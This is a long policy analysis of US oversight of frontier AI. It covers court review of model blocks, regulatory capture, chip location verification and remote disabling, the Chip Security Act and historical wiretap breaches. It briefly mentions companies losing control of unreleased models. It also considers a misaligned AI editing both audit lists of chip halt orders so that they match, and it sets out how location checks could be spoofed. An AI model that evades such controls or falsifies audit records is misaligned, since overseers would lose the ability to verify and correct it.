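Unless a new statute provides otherwise, US administrative law already lets a company ask a federal court to overturn an arbitrary refusal or to compel a decision after an unreasonable delay. But judges often tolerate delays of months, and the model stays off the market while the case continues. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would let companies challenge a block in federal court. That right would protect companies much less if the block stayed in force until the ruling.

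The alternative is to require the government to win in court before it can block anything. The company then carries on during the case, so the public bears the risk if the model is dangerous.

US merger law has a compromise that an AI licensing law could copy. Companies planning a large merger notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days. They may then complete the deal unless the authorities ask for more information or a court stops them. A similar rule for AI would prevent officials from blocking a model by not answering, but it would also let dangerous models through if the agency could not examine them in time. If companies had to wait for explicit approval instead, an understaffed agency would cause delays. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, makes the related point that a testing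 requirement has force only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

The November 2026 election has complicated the choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have majorities in both chambers but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has little reason to sign a law that limits discretion he already exercises. If he signed a strong blocking power into law, his own Commerce Department would hold that power until January 2029.

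### Approval in return for favours

Capture happens when a faction, company, foreign power or AI system gains control of an overseer and uses it for its own ends. In political capture, the government of the day uses approval to reward loyalty or extract concessions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that vetting models before release makes this easy because a laboratory can't earn revenue from a model until the government approves it. The early conditions for approval may serve the public, but later ones could restrict what a model says.

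The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It also imagines a president approving a model from a company his family has invested in while holding back a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Center cites no approval that the administration has already traded for political support. It accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic's Mythos model.

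The closest real example is Anthropic's concessions before the Commerce Department lifted its controls in June. Most of them plausibly served national security, so the episode shows that officials can bargain over approval, but not that they did so for partisan gain. Secrecy makes it hard to tell bargaining for security from bargaining for partisan gain. Officials may not need to make a demand, since a company with a pending application can guess what would please the administration.

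The Center wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, and possibly to give itself the power to override the decision. Disclosure would matter most for informal requests, because courts cannot review them if nobody records them.

### Rules written by the industry

In industry capture, companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with a great deal at stake can organise easily, while millions of customers each lose too little to resist. The power to keep out new competitors is especially valuable to existing firms. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was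 created in 1938.

Stigler's theory predicts that the largest AI companies will welcome licensing, because they can afford audits that a start-up cannot. OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That fits the theory, but a company that feared its own technology would also have asked for licensing.

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 despite opposition from most of the large carriers, and the board later closed, which counts against the theory. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that capture is a matter of degree and that critics often allege it on weak evidence. They also describe a corrosive form, in which an industry weakens its regulation instead of using it to keep out competitors.

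A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, looks more like this corrosive form. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) analyses the draft. Outside evaluators would assess companies for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

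To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Hashim attributes the draft to a company protecting itself after a capricious government had targeted it. That motive explains the requirement to go to court, which would have stopped an order like the one in June from taking effect on an official's word alone. It does not explain the self-certified evaluators or the ban on federal standards, which do little to prevent favouritism and make things easier for developers. Hashim also praises the draft's stricter provisions on company security, containment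 failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other problems. By December all three leading proposals in Congress left stronger state laws in place. Anthropic had not got its way, at least while AI safety was attracting so much public attention, but companies may have more influence later, when an agency settles technical details that few voters follow.

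### Government standards or company standards

In an essay shortly before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei supported a law giving the government power to block dangerous models, provided that it included safeguards against favouritism. The order strengthened his case for both the law and the safeguards, because officials stopped a model with neither in place.

Many advocates of regulation are more worried about leaving the standards to companies. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The signatories included Girish Sastry, lead author of the 2024 warning about compute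 controls. None of the letter's minimum demands addresses government misuse of the standards.

The letter's demands are still compatible with Amodei's condition, because the coalition asked for standards rather than ministerial discretion. Like any general rule, a published standard leaves officials less room for favouritism, and it also stops a company from writing its own test. A standard works only as far as evaluators can measure the danger. Where they can't, someone must judge whether a model is safe enough, and both politicians and companies will try to influence that person.

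## Chip tracking and remote disabling

A licensing authority has little control over a developer that trains its models on smuggled chips. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. In the usual scheme, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, then relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

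US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious chip shipments, a tactic that Reuters uncovered and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) describes. Each device tracks only the shipment that carries it, whereas location verification would repeatedly check the location of exported chips for as long as they run.

### Measuring distance by time

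GPS works badly for this purpose because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative times a message. It needs a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, and a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a clock.
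2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Only a holder of the secret key can produce a valid one, and nobody can prepare it in advance because the number is new.
4. The server multiplies the time by the speed of the signal and halves the result, which gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, because light travels at most about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. That lower limit is less certain because a smuggler might use a faster radio link for part of the route. The 10 milliseconds also include the time the chip needs to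 sign its reply, so the chip is probably nearer than either limit.

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out China, because at the speed of light the chip could be at most 1,500 km away, and even the island of Hainan in China's far south is nearly 2,000 km away. With a 20-millisecond reply, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so it could be in China.

Congestion, a detour or a deliberate delay can make a chip look farther from the server than it is, but nobody can make it look nearer without copying its key or tampering with the server. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or its owner may have a bad connection. An unplugged, stored or broken chip does not reply at all.

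The overseer has to decide how many late or missing replies are suspicious. If suspicion only leads to an inspection, a mistake does little harm to an innocent owner. But if the chips are disabled in response, an attacker could shut down a data centre by slowing its network.

Each check records which chip responded, roughly where it was and when. It reveals nothing about the program, data or model. But records from thousands of chips would show where a company is building, how large each site is and when equipment moves.

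*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that verifying chips' locations with software alone is feasible and relatively cheap, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. Transformer reports the institute's estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, for an annual total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. Updating the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls them, might cost less than $1 million.

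*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares timing with GPS, video inspections, inventory software and other methods, and judges only timing and physical inspections good enough. According to Tavenner's interview with one of the researchers, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results, and they warn that timing has serious shortcomings that policymakers have neglected.

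Location checks cannot prevent remote access, because a chip can pass every check while someone in another country uses it over the internet. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

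### From a location report to an off switch

A location report gives an overseer less power than any other hardware control. The table lists five controls in order of how much power they give.

| Control | What the overseer can do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Location report | Learn roughly where a chip is | A software update on recent chips |
| Usage report | Learn how much computing a chip does, and perhaps whether it is training a model | A rule for cloud companies, or new hardware if the owner might cheat |
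| Geofence | Stop a chip from working outside a permitted area | Software if the owner cooperates, probably protected hardware if not |
| Renewable operating licence | Stop a chip by not renewing its permission | New hardware, if the chip is to resist its owner |
| Remote disabling | Stop a chip at once | A legal order to the data centre, or new hardware if the operator would refuse |

Governments could get usage reports fairly easily from cloud companies, which already record chip-hours and power consumption for billing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chips also count their operations, but the company designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. A meter that an owner cannot falsify would take 18 months to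 four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

A geofence uses location checks to restrict where a chip works. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that mature methods can already do this, as well as show where a chip has been. In a simple version, the chip's software would not start a job without a recent successful check. An owner who could reinstall older software would avoid the restriction, so a geofence meant to stop skilled smugglers would probably need protection inside the chip.

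Operating licences depend on hardware for the same reason. Ansari calculates that 10,000 of the security blocks proposed for this purpose would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100 chip, but no working prototype exists.

A government often doesn't need special chips for remote disabling. It can order a data centre on its territory to switch off the power, much as the Commerce Department used a letter to stop Anthropic's models. The operator can then object, go to court or refuse. An overseer needs special chips when it wants to stop them without the operator's cooperation. Bypassing the operator is useful against smugglers and hostile states, but it also removes a person who might have resisted an improper order.

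A location system would provide much of what the stronger controls need, including working keys, servers and a list of who should have which chip. A later government could add a geofence with far less work than building one from scratch.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering location checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page. In June, Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

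The June text gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country the Secretary names. Timing checks would qualify, but so would regular on-site audits or certificates from a reliable company that keeps control of the chips. The Secretary could demand different mechanisms from different regions and companies. This helps where smuggling risk varies, but it leaves the same room for favouritism as a discretionary licence.

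The requirement covers only chips that leave the United States and are meant for data centres. Supporters say the bill rules out anything more intrusive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

The text does not clearly prohibit the Secretary from requiring a kill switch. Nothing in it may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so the Secretary would have no duty to require one. A neighbouring clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. A court might still read the wording as a prohibition, as supporters do.

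The bill would also require the Secretary to assess possible stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. The Secretary could then make these mechanisms compulsory for new exports. Geofences and operating licences are ways to prevent such use.

According to the Action Fund, location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text does not guarantee this, because the Secretary could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user and require sellers to supply the information. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. A treaty might well need such a record, but enforcing a treaty is a separate purpose from catching smugglers.

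A chip owner would find it hard to challenge misuse. The bill adopts two provisions of the 2018 export-control act. One keeps confidential much of the information exporters provide, and the other exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. Companies could still argue in court that officials had violated the constitution or exceeded their powers.

By November the Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Scott agreed to attach three chip-export bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval negotiators needed and that they expected to release the final text within days.

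### Nvidia's objection and China's questions

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in route for government access. Nvidia accepts monitoring software as long as the customer knows about it and controls it.

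This is a good argument against operating licences and remote disabling, because one stolen key might stop a great many chips. It is much weaker against location checks, which cannot stop a chip from working. The Action Fund uses Nvidia's distinction against it, arguing that the chip's owner would be able to see and control the timing software. But Nvidia was defending optional features. If the law required location checks, an owner who switched off the software would soon have their chips listed as missing.

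The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted differently in private, saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

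Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist tracking and remote disabling, because foreign customers may avoid chips they suspect the US government controls. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the company about the security of its chips. Nvidia responded by publicly denying that they had backdoors or kill switches, according to Transformer, which links the questions to the tracking bill. The suspicion suited China, which is trying to replace foreign chips with its own.

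Foreign customers have some reason to worry about remote disabling, because they would have to trust both Nvidia and future US governments not to do it. A customer cannot easily prove that a chip has no hidden switch, and a supplier that delivers a location check in one firmware update could deliver a restriction in the next. The bill's assurances about kill switches bind only American officials, and Congress can amend them.

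### The Nvidia hearings

Tracking depends on the manufacturer's honesty even if the timing works perfectly. The manufacturer installs the secret keys, writes the firmware and records the first buyer of each chip. A dishonest manufacturer could copy a chip's key to a machine beside the landmark server, and that machine would give prompt, valid replies while the chip itself ran in China. It could also leave chips off the list or find excuses for missed checks.

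Congress is now investigating what Nvidia knew about smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. At the December 2026 hearing he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days before the hearing.

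Huang says in his defence that Nvidia did not know, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

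None of this proves that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers. But a manufacturer earns as much from a chip that ends up in China as from one that stays in Singapore, so it has little reason to look hard for diversion. A system that relied on the manufacturer's own certificates would leave that incentive in place.

CSET proposes that a third party, certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, run the servers. Nvidia could then no longer hide a late reply. The third party would still depend on Nvidia for genuine keys, so someone would also have to inspect how the company installs them.

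The investigation now also involves the government. Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* relays an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick was the only cabinet member to resist a crackdown on the diversion of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese AI companies. This remains an allegation. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

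Huang had resigned in November over the affair, and Nvidia's board reinstated him within weeks. The board said it had relied on input from senior US officials in concluding that his return posed no security risk, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. Huang testified that President Trump had called him twice during his absence. An administration this close to a company may be slow to act on evidence against it.

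A Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. An independent log of location checks could settle similar disputes by showing when chips went missing and who received the alerts. The March version of the bill required a rule making companies report failed checks to the department, but the June version leaves that to the Commerce Secretary.

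## Wiretap systems that outsiders took over

Tracking or disabling chips would give an overseer built-in access to equipment that belongs to other people. Telephone networks have had such access for decades so that police can wiretap calls. Security specialists call any built-in way for authorities to reach otherwise protected communications or data "exceptional access". Its history is some of the best evidence on the security assumption that no intruder can take over an overseer's controls.

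### How lawful interception works

Details differ between countries, but a wiretap usually takes four steps, as Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* (2007):

1. A police officer obtains a warrant from a court and takes it to the target's phone company.
2. An employee of the company enters the target's number in a management program.
3. The switch, the computer that connects calls, copies the target's calls as they pass through it.
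4. The switch sends the copy to a phone line that the police use, while the original call continues as normal.

In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to keep their networks capable of wiretapping. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* section requires carriers to ensure that interception happens "only in accordance with a court order or other lawful authorization" and that one of their employees takes part.

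Both safeguards are outside the switch, which copies the calls of every number on its list. It can't check for a warrant or distinguish an employee from an intruder who has the employee's password. The arrangement therefore assumes that only authorised people can change the list. A carrier may fail to ensure this even when a statute requires it to.

Ericsson, the Swedish maker of many switches, offered a partial remedy. Its management program kept a list of the taps that staff had requested, and the switch kept a list of the taps in operation. An auditor who compared the two could spot a tap that staff had not requested.

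### Vodafone Greece

In early 2003 an Ericsson upgrade added the tapping function to the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. Vodafone had not bought the program for managing taps, so its switches could tap calls but it had no list of requests to check the taps against. The Greek decree on interception procedures did not take effect until March 2005.

By then, intruders had been using the function for months. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, they installed hidden software that started taps directly, kept them off the official list and sent the copied calls to mobile phones they controlled. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, journalists and peace activists.

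The taps ran for almost seven months. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked some text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and on 4 March Ericsson reported the hidden software. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, commenting in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), stressed the importance of logs, including those kept for purposes other than security.

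Vodafone then made the intruders harder to catch. It removed the software at once, which almost certainly warned them before the police could locate the phones that received the calls. A later upgrade wiped access records, and the company destroyed its visitors' books on the usual schedule. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had identified the intruders. Suspicion had fallen on company insiders and on American intelligence agencies, without conclusive evidence against either. Investigators found no recordings, so nobody knows how much the intruders heard.

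The intruders used a function that Vodafone had not ordered and did not use. A chip maker could create the same situation by shipping a disabling feature for possible later use, before anyone has set up the records and inspections that would reveal misuse.

### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024, news emerged that Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, had broken into American phone and internet companies. The campaign began in 2019, according to *'Salt Typhoon' Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms* (Nusca, 2025), so parts of it may have gone unnoticed for five years. The FBI eventually counted hundreds of affected American companies, and organisations in more than 80 countries. China has reportedly denied involvement.

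The hackers breached at least nine US carriers and reached the systems that hold wiretap requests at several of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers obtained customers' call records, the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

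Each loss hurt different people. The hackers took more than a million call records, probably mostly of people around Washington, DC, according to an FBI official in Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). They targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, including Donald Trump. The stolen surveillance requests exposed the government. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said in an interview carried by the Daily Herald that the stolen material helped the hackers map whom the United States suspected of spying. A foreign intelligence service with that information can withdraw an agent before an arrest.

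The wiretap systems were only partly to blame. The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems* reports that officials described them as "one of several targets" and corrected earlier reports that the hackers had focused on them. The hackers got into the networks through publicly known weaknesses and could have stolen call records from a carrier that had no wiretap system. The wiretap systems also gave them a ready-made list of suspects. It is unclear whether the hackers used the interception function to listen to calls, as the Greek intruders did, or only read the records.

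The hackers were difficult to remove, and in December 2024 officials could not say with certainty that they had left. T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). After months of searching, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues found a compromised machine in a data centre and physically cut its cable.

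Intruders have since reached the FBI's own surveillance records. In February 2026 the bureau began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores data on whom its targets call and who calls them. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the intruders used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure to get past the FBI's defences. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reports that the breach exposed those numbers and treats a Chinese role as suspected but unconfirmed. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI hacking tool in several recent intrusions, including into sensitive CIA and FBI networks (quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026)). An agency that held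 AI shutdown commands or chip-tracking records would face the same attackers.

A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 described "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years, according to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their whole networks. Ten months later, after a change of administration, it withdrew the ruling. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) argues that the act covers only part of a carrier's network and that voluntary cooperation works better. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, dissented on the ground that companies have few incentives to fix such weaknesses. After the withdrawal,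 carriers still had to provide wiretap access but no longer had the broader duty to secure the rest of their networks.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip failed without anyone breaking into it. The US government announced it in April 1993, after learning that AT&T planned to sell a device that would encrypt phone calls and make wiretaps useless. The National Security Agency designed the chip to replace the encryption in AT&T's device. It encrypted calls strongly but let the government decrypt them, an arrangement known as key escrow.

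Each call had a temporary key, and the chip sent a copy of that key along with the call, locked with a second key unique to the chip. Two government agencies each held one share of the second key, and neither share worked alone. Officials conducting a wiretap would get both shares, combine them to unlock the temporary key, and decrypt the call. To stop users from leaving out the locked copy, the receiving chip decrypted a call only after the copy had passed a check.

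Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check was weak. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that it relied on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user's computer could try fake copies until one passed, which would take about that many attempts. The call would then work normally and stay encrypted, but the government could not unlock it.

The flaw therefore let users shut the government out, but it did not let strangers listen in. In an argument against the Chip Security Act, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrongly says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor".

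Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994, a year after the announcement. Clipper had hardly spread by then, and AT&T was the only company ever to build a full product around it, which cost more than $1,000. Blaze mentions nobody who suffered from the flaw. The project mainly hurt AT&T, which had recalled its original model, and customers who would have preferred a phone without government access. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung identified further attacks on Clipper and other escrow designs. The government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway, because the store of keys would have attracted thieves and because software could encrypt calls almost for free.

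Clipper is mainly a warning about the designers' competence. They split the keys between two agencies but classified the details of the check, so outside researchers could find the flaw only by experimenting on the hardware. An operating licence for AI chips depends on a similar check, in which the chip verifies that a permission is genuine. If owners learned to fool this check, the overseer might still believe that every chip was under control.

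### "Keys Under Doormats" and the reply to it

When police and intelligence agencies renewed their demands for access in the 2010s, fifteen security specialists, Blaze and Bellovin among them, set out the case against it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, make three technical arguments:

- Good systems delete keys after use, so that a later thief cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access means keeping those keys or an equivalent.
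- Every added function makes a system more complex, and complexity creates flaws. An access function is especially hard to test because the police use it in secret.
- Whoever holds the keys becomes a target, and a single theft could expose a huge number of people.

Abelson and colleagues also ask who would govern such access. They doubt that anyone could ensure respect for human rights and the rule of law everywhere, because a product sold worldwide would face demands from many governments, including some that jail their critics.

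William Barr, then the US attorney general, gave perhaps the best reply in a speech in July 2019. He argued that no product is perfectly secure, so lawful access should be judged by whether it makes a product materially less secure. Technology companies already hold central keys for software updates, and he knew of no case in which a thief had defeated encryption by stealing one. He weighed any added risk against the crimes that police cannot solve because they cannot read encrypted evidence.

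The evidence on that benefit is mixed. Blaze cites official figures showing that police encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But popular messaging apps adopted strong encryption by default only later, so the figures are little guide to the present. Barr's confidence in company keys also looks less justified now. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials, including the commerce secretary, according to the government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

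Barr's test is still the right one for AI controls, but the result depends on the control. Chip makers already sign and distribute firmware, so a location check delivered as an update adds little to what a thief could already do. Remote disabling adds much more, because a thief could use it to shut down working chips quickly. Supporters of a strong off switch can reply that the benefit is also larger, since preventing a catastrophe matters more than solving a crime. That argument works only if the switch would stop the catastrophe, which it might not do if an intruder controlled it.

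### Stolen commands and stolen records

Owners and users would quickly notice most abuse of a halt command, because a shutdown is obvious to everyone who relies on the machine. Anthropic's customers knew within hours that its models had gone offline in June. A wiretap is useful only while the target doesn't know about it, and the Greek prime minister learned of the tap on his phone only after about seven months.

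Quick discovery does not prevent the damage. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips wastes $4.8 million of computing time a day. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that people could die if the chips supported health care or critical infrastructure with no backup. One stolen signing key might also affect every chip that accepts it, whereas a wiretap has to pick out particular phones.

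An intruder could also secretly copy a halt key and keep it for a war. When the intruder used it, owners would see that their chips had stopped but might blame a fault or an expired licence. If the intruder only slowed the chips slightly, owners might not notice for a long time.

Theft of records may go on for years, as it did with Salt Typhoon, because nothing stops working to reveal it. An overseer can't undo the theft by restarting a system, as it could after wrongly stopping chips, because the thief keeps the copied records. A regulator's list of suspected smugglers would be especially sensitive, because suspects who saw it could move their chips before inspectors arrived.

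The best safeguard for records is to collect little and delete it early, while a halt command needs checks before anyone can send it and a fast way to undo it.

| AI measure | Closest precedent | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location reports without a command channel | Stolen call records | Learn roughly where chips are, but not stop them |
| Usage reports | Stolen call records | Learn when and how heavily a company uses its chips |
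| A regulator's file of suspects | Wiretap requests copied by Salt Typhoon | Warn suspects, or sell the file |
| Operating licences | Clipper, for control through keys and hardware | Block renewals, or issue licences to banned users |
| Remote disabling | The tapping function at Vodafone Greece | Stop chips directly |
| A written order to a company | None of the three cases | Very little, unless staff believe a forged order |

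The Center for Cybersecurity Policy treats location checks as a possible way for intruders to disable chips. They could do so if the checking software has a serious flaw, or if the law requires chips to stop working after a failed check. Otherwise there is no halt command for an intruder to steal, but the location records still need protection, particularly those for chips in military and government buildings.

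Ericsson's comparison of two lists would suit remote disabling well. One body could keep a list of the halt orders that officials had approved, while data centres recorded the halts that chips had carried out. An inspector could then find any halt that lacked an approved order. The two lists would need separate systems and separate staff, because an intruder who could edit both, whether a foreign spy or a misaligned AI, could make them match.

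## How safety registries acquire other uses

Even if a registry is never stolen, its rightful owner can do harm by putting it to a new use. Function creep is the spread of a system or dataset to purposes other than the one that justified it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each change looks like a small extension of existing work, so people don't debate it as they would have debated a new system.

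The process usually has five steps:

1. An authority collects data for a purpose that most people accept.
2. Once the authority has paid for the system, another use costs very little.
3. Another agency or a new government asks for the data.
4. Officials change the legal limit, reinterpret it or ignore it.
5. People already on the list cannot withdraw, although they gave their details under the old rules.

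A registry's new use may be a good one, such as when a chip registry is used to verify a treaty. But the worst historical cases of reuse involved registries that were created for ordinary administration.

### Dutch population registers

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. In 1938 they switched to a separate card for each resident, which officials updated whenever the person moved or married. The country's chief statistician said the system would follow people "from cradle to grave" and help with administration and social research, as Seltzer and Anderson recount in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001). The cards also recorded religion, and they were in use when Germany invaded in May 1940.

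The registers recorded who belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the Nazi definition of a Jew depended mainly on grandparents, so the occupiers had no ready-made list. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) reports that J. L. Lentz, the head of the registration inspectorate, warned that tracing everyone's ancestry would take years. In January 1941 the occupiers instead ordered anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register within a month. Very few people failed to register, partly because many assumed that officials could easily find the information in existing records.

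Lentz's office processed the forms on a rented punch-card machine and counted 140,001 people as fully Jewish and 20,885 as partly Jewish. Clerks marked these people's cards in the local registers. In 1942 municipalities took current addresses from those registers and sent them to the office that organised the deportations.

Griffioen and Zeller report in *The Netherlands* that about 74 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 38 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Many historians have attributed part of the difference to the thorough Dutch registration. But Belgium had a separate register of Jews, which all its municipalities helped to compile. Griffioen and Zeller give more weight to the German police, who had almost complete control of deportations from the Netherlands. The police issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, which discouraged people from hiding,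 and later cancelled them. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only in 1943, after most of the deportations.

Tammes compared 21 occupied or collaborating countries and areas. On average, a larger share of Jews were killed where registration was less complete, but the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison of Dutch municipalities found no significant effect either. These results show that the killers did not need a register, though registers may still have made a difference. In much of eastern Europe, German units and local helpers shot people near their homes. In the Netherlands, the authorities used registered addresses to summon or fetch most Jews. Because almost every Dutch municipality cooperated, Tammes could not compare places with and without registration. He accepts that the high Dutch death rate seems partly due to registration.

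### The US census and Japanese Americans

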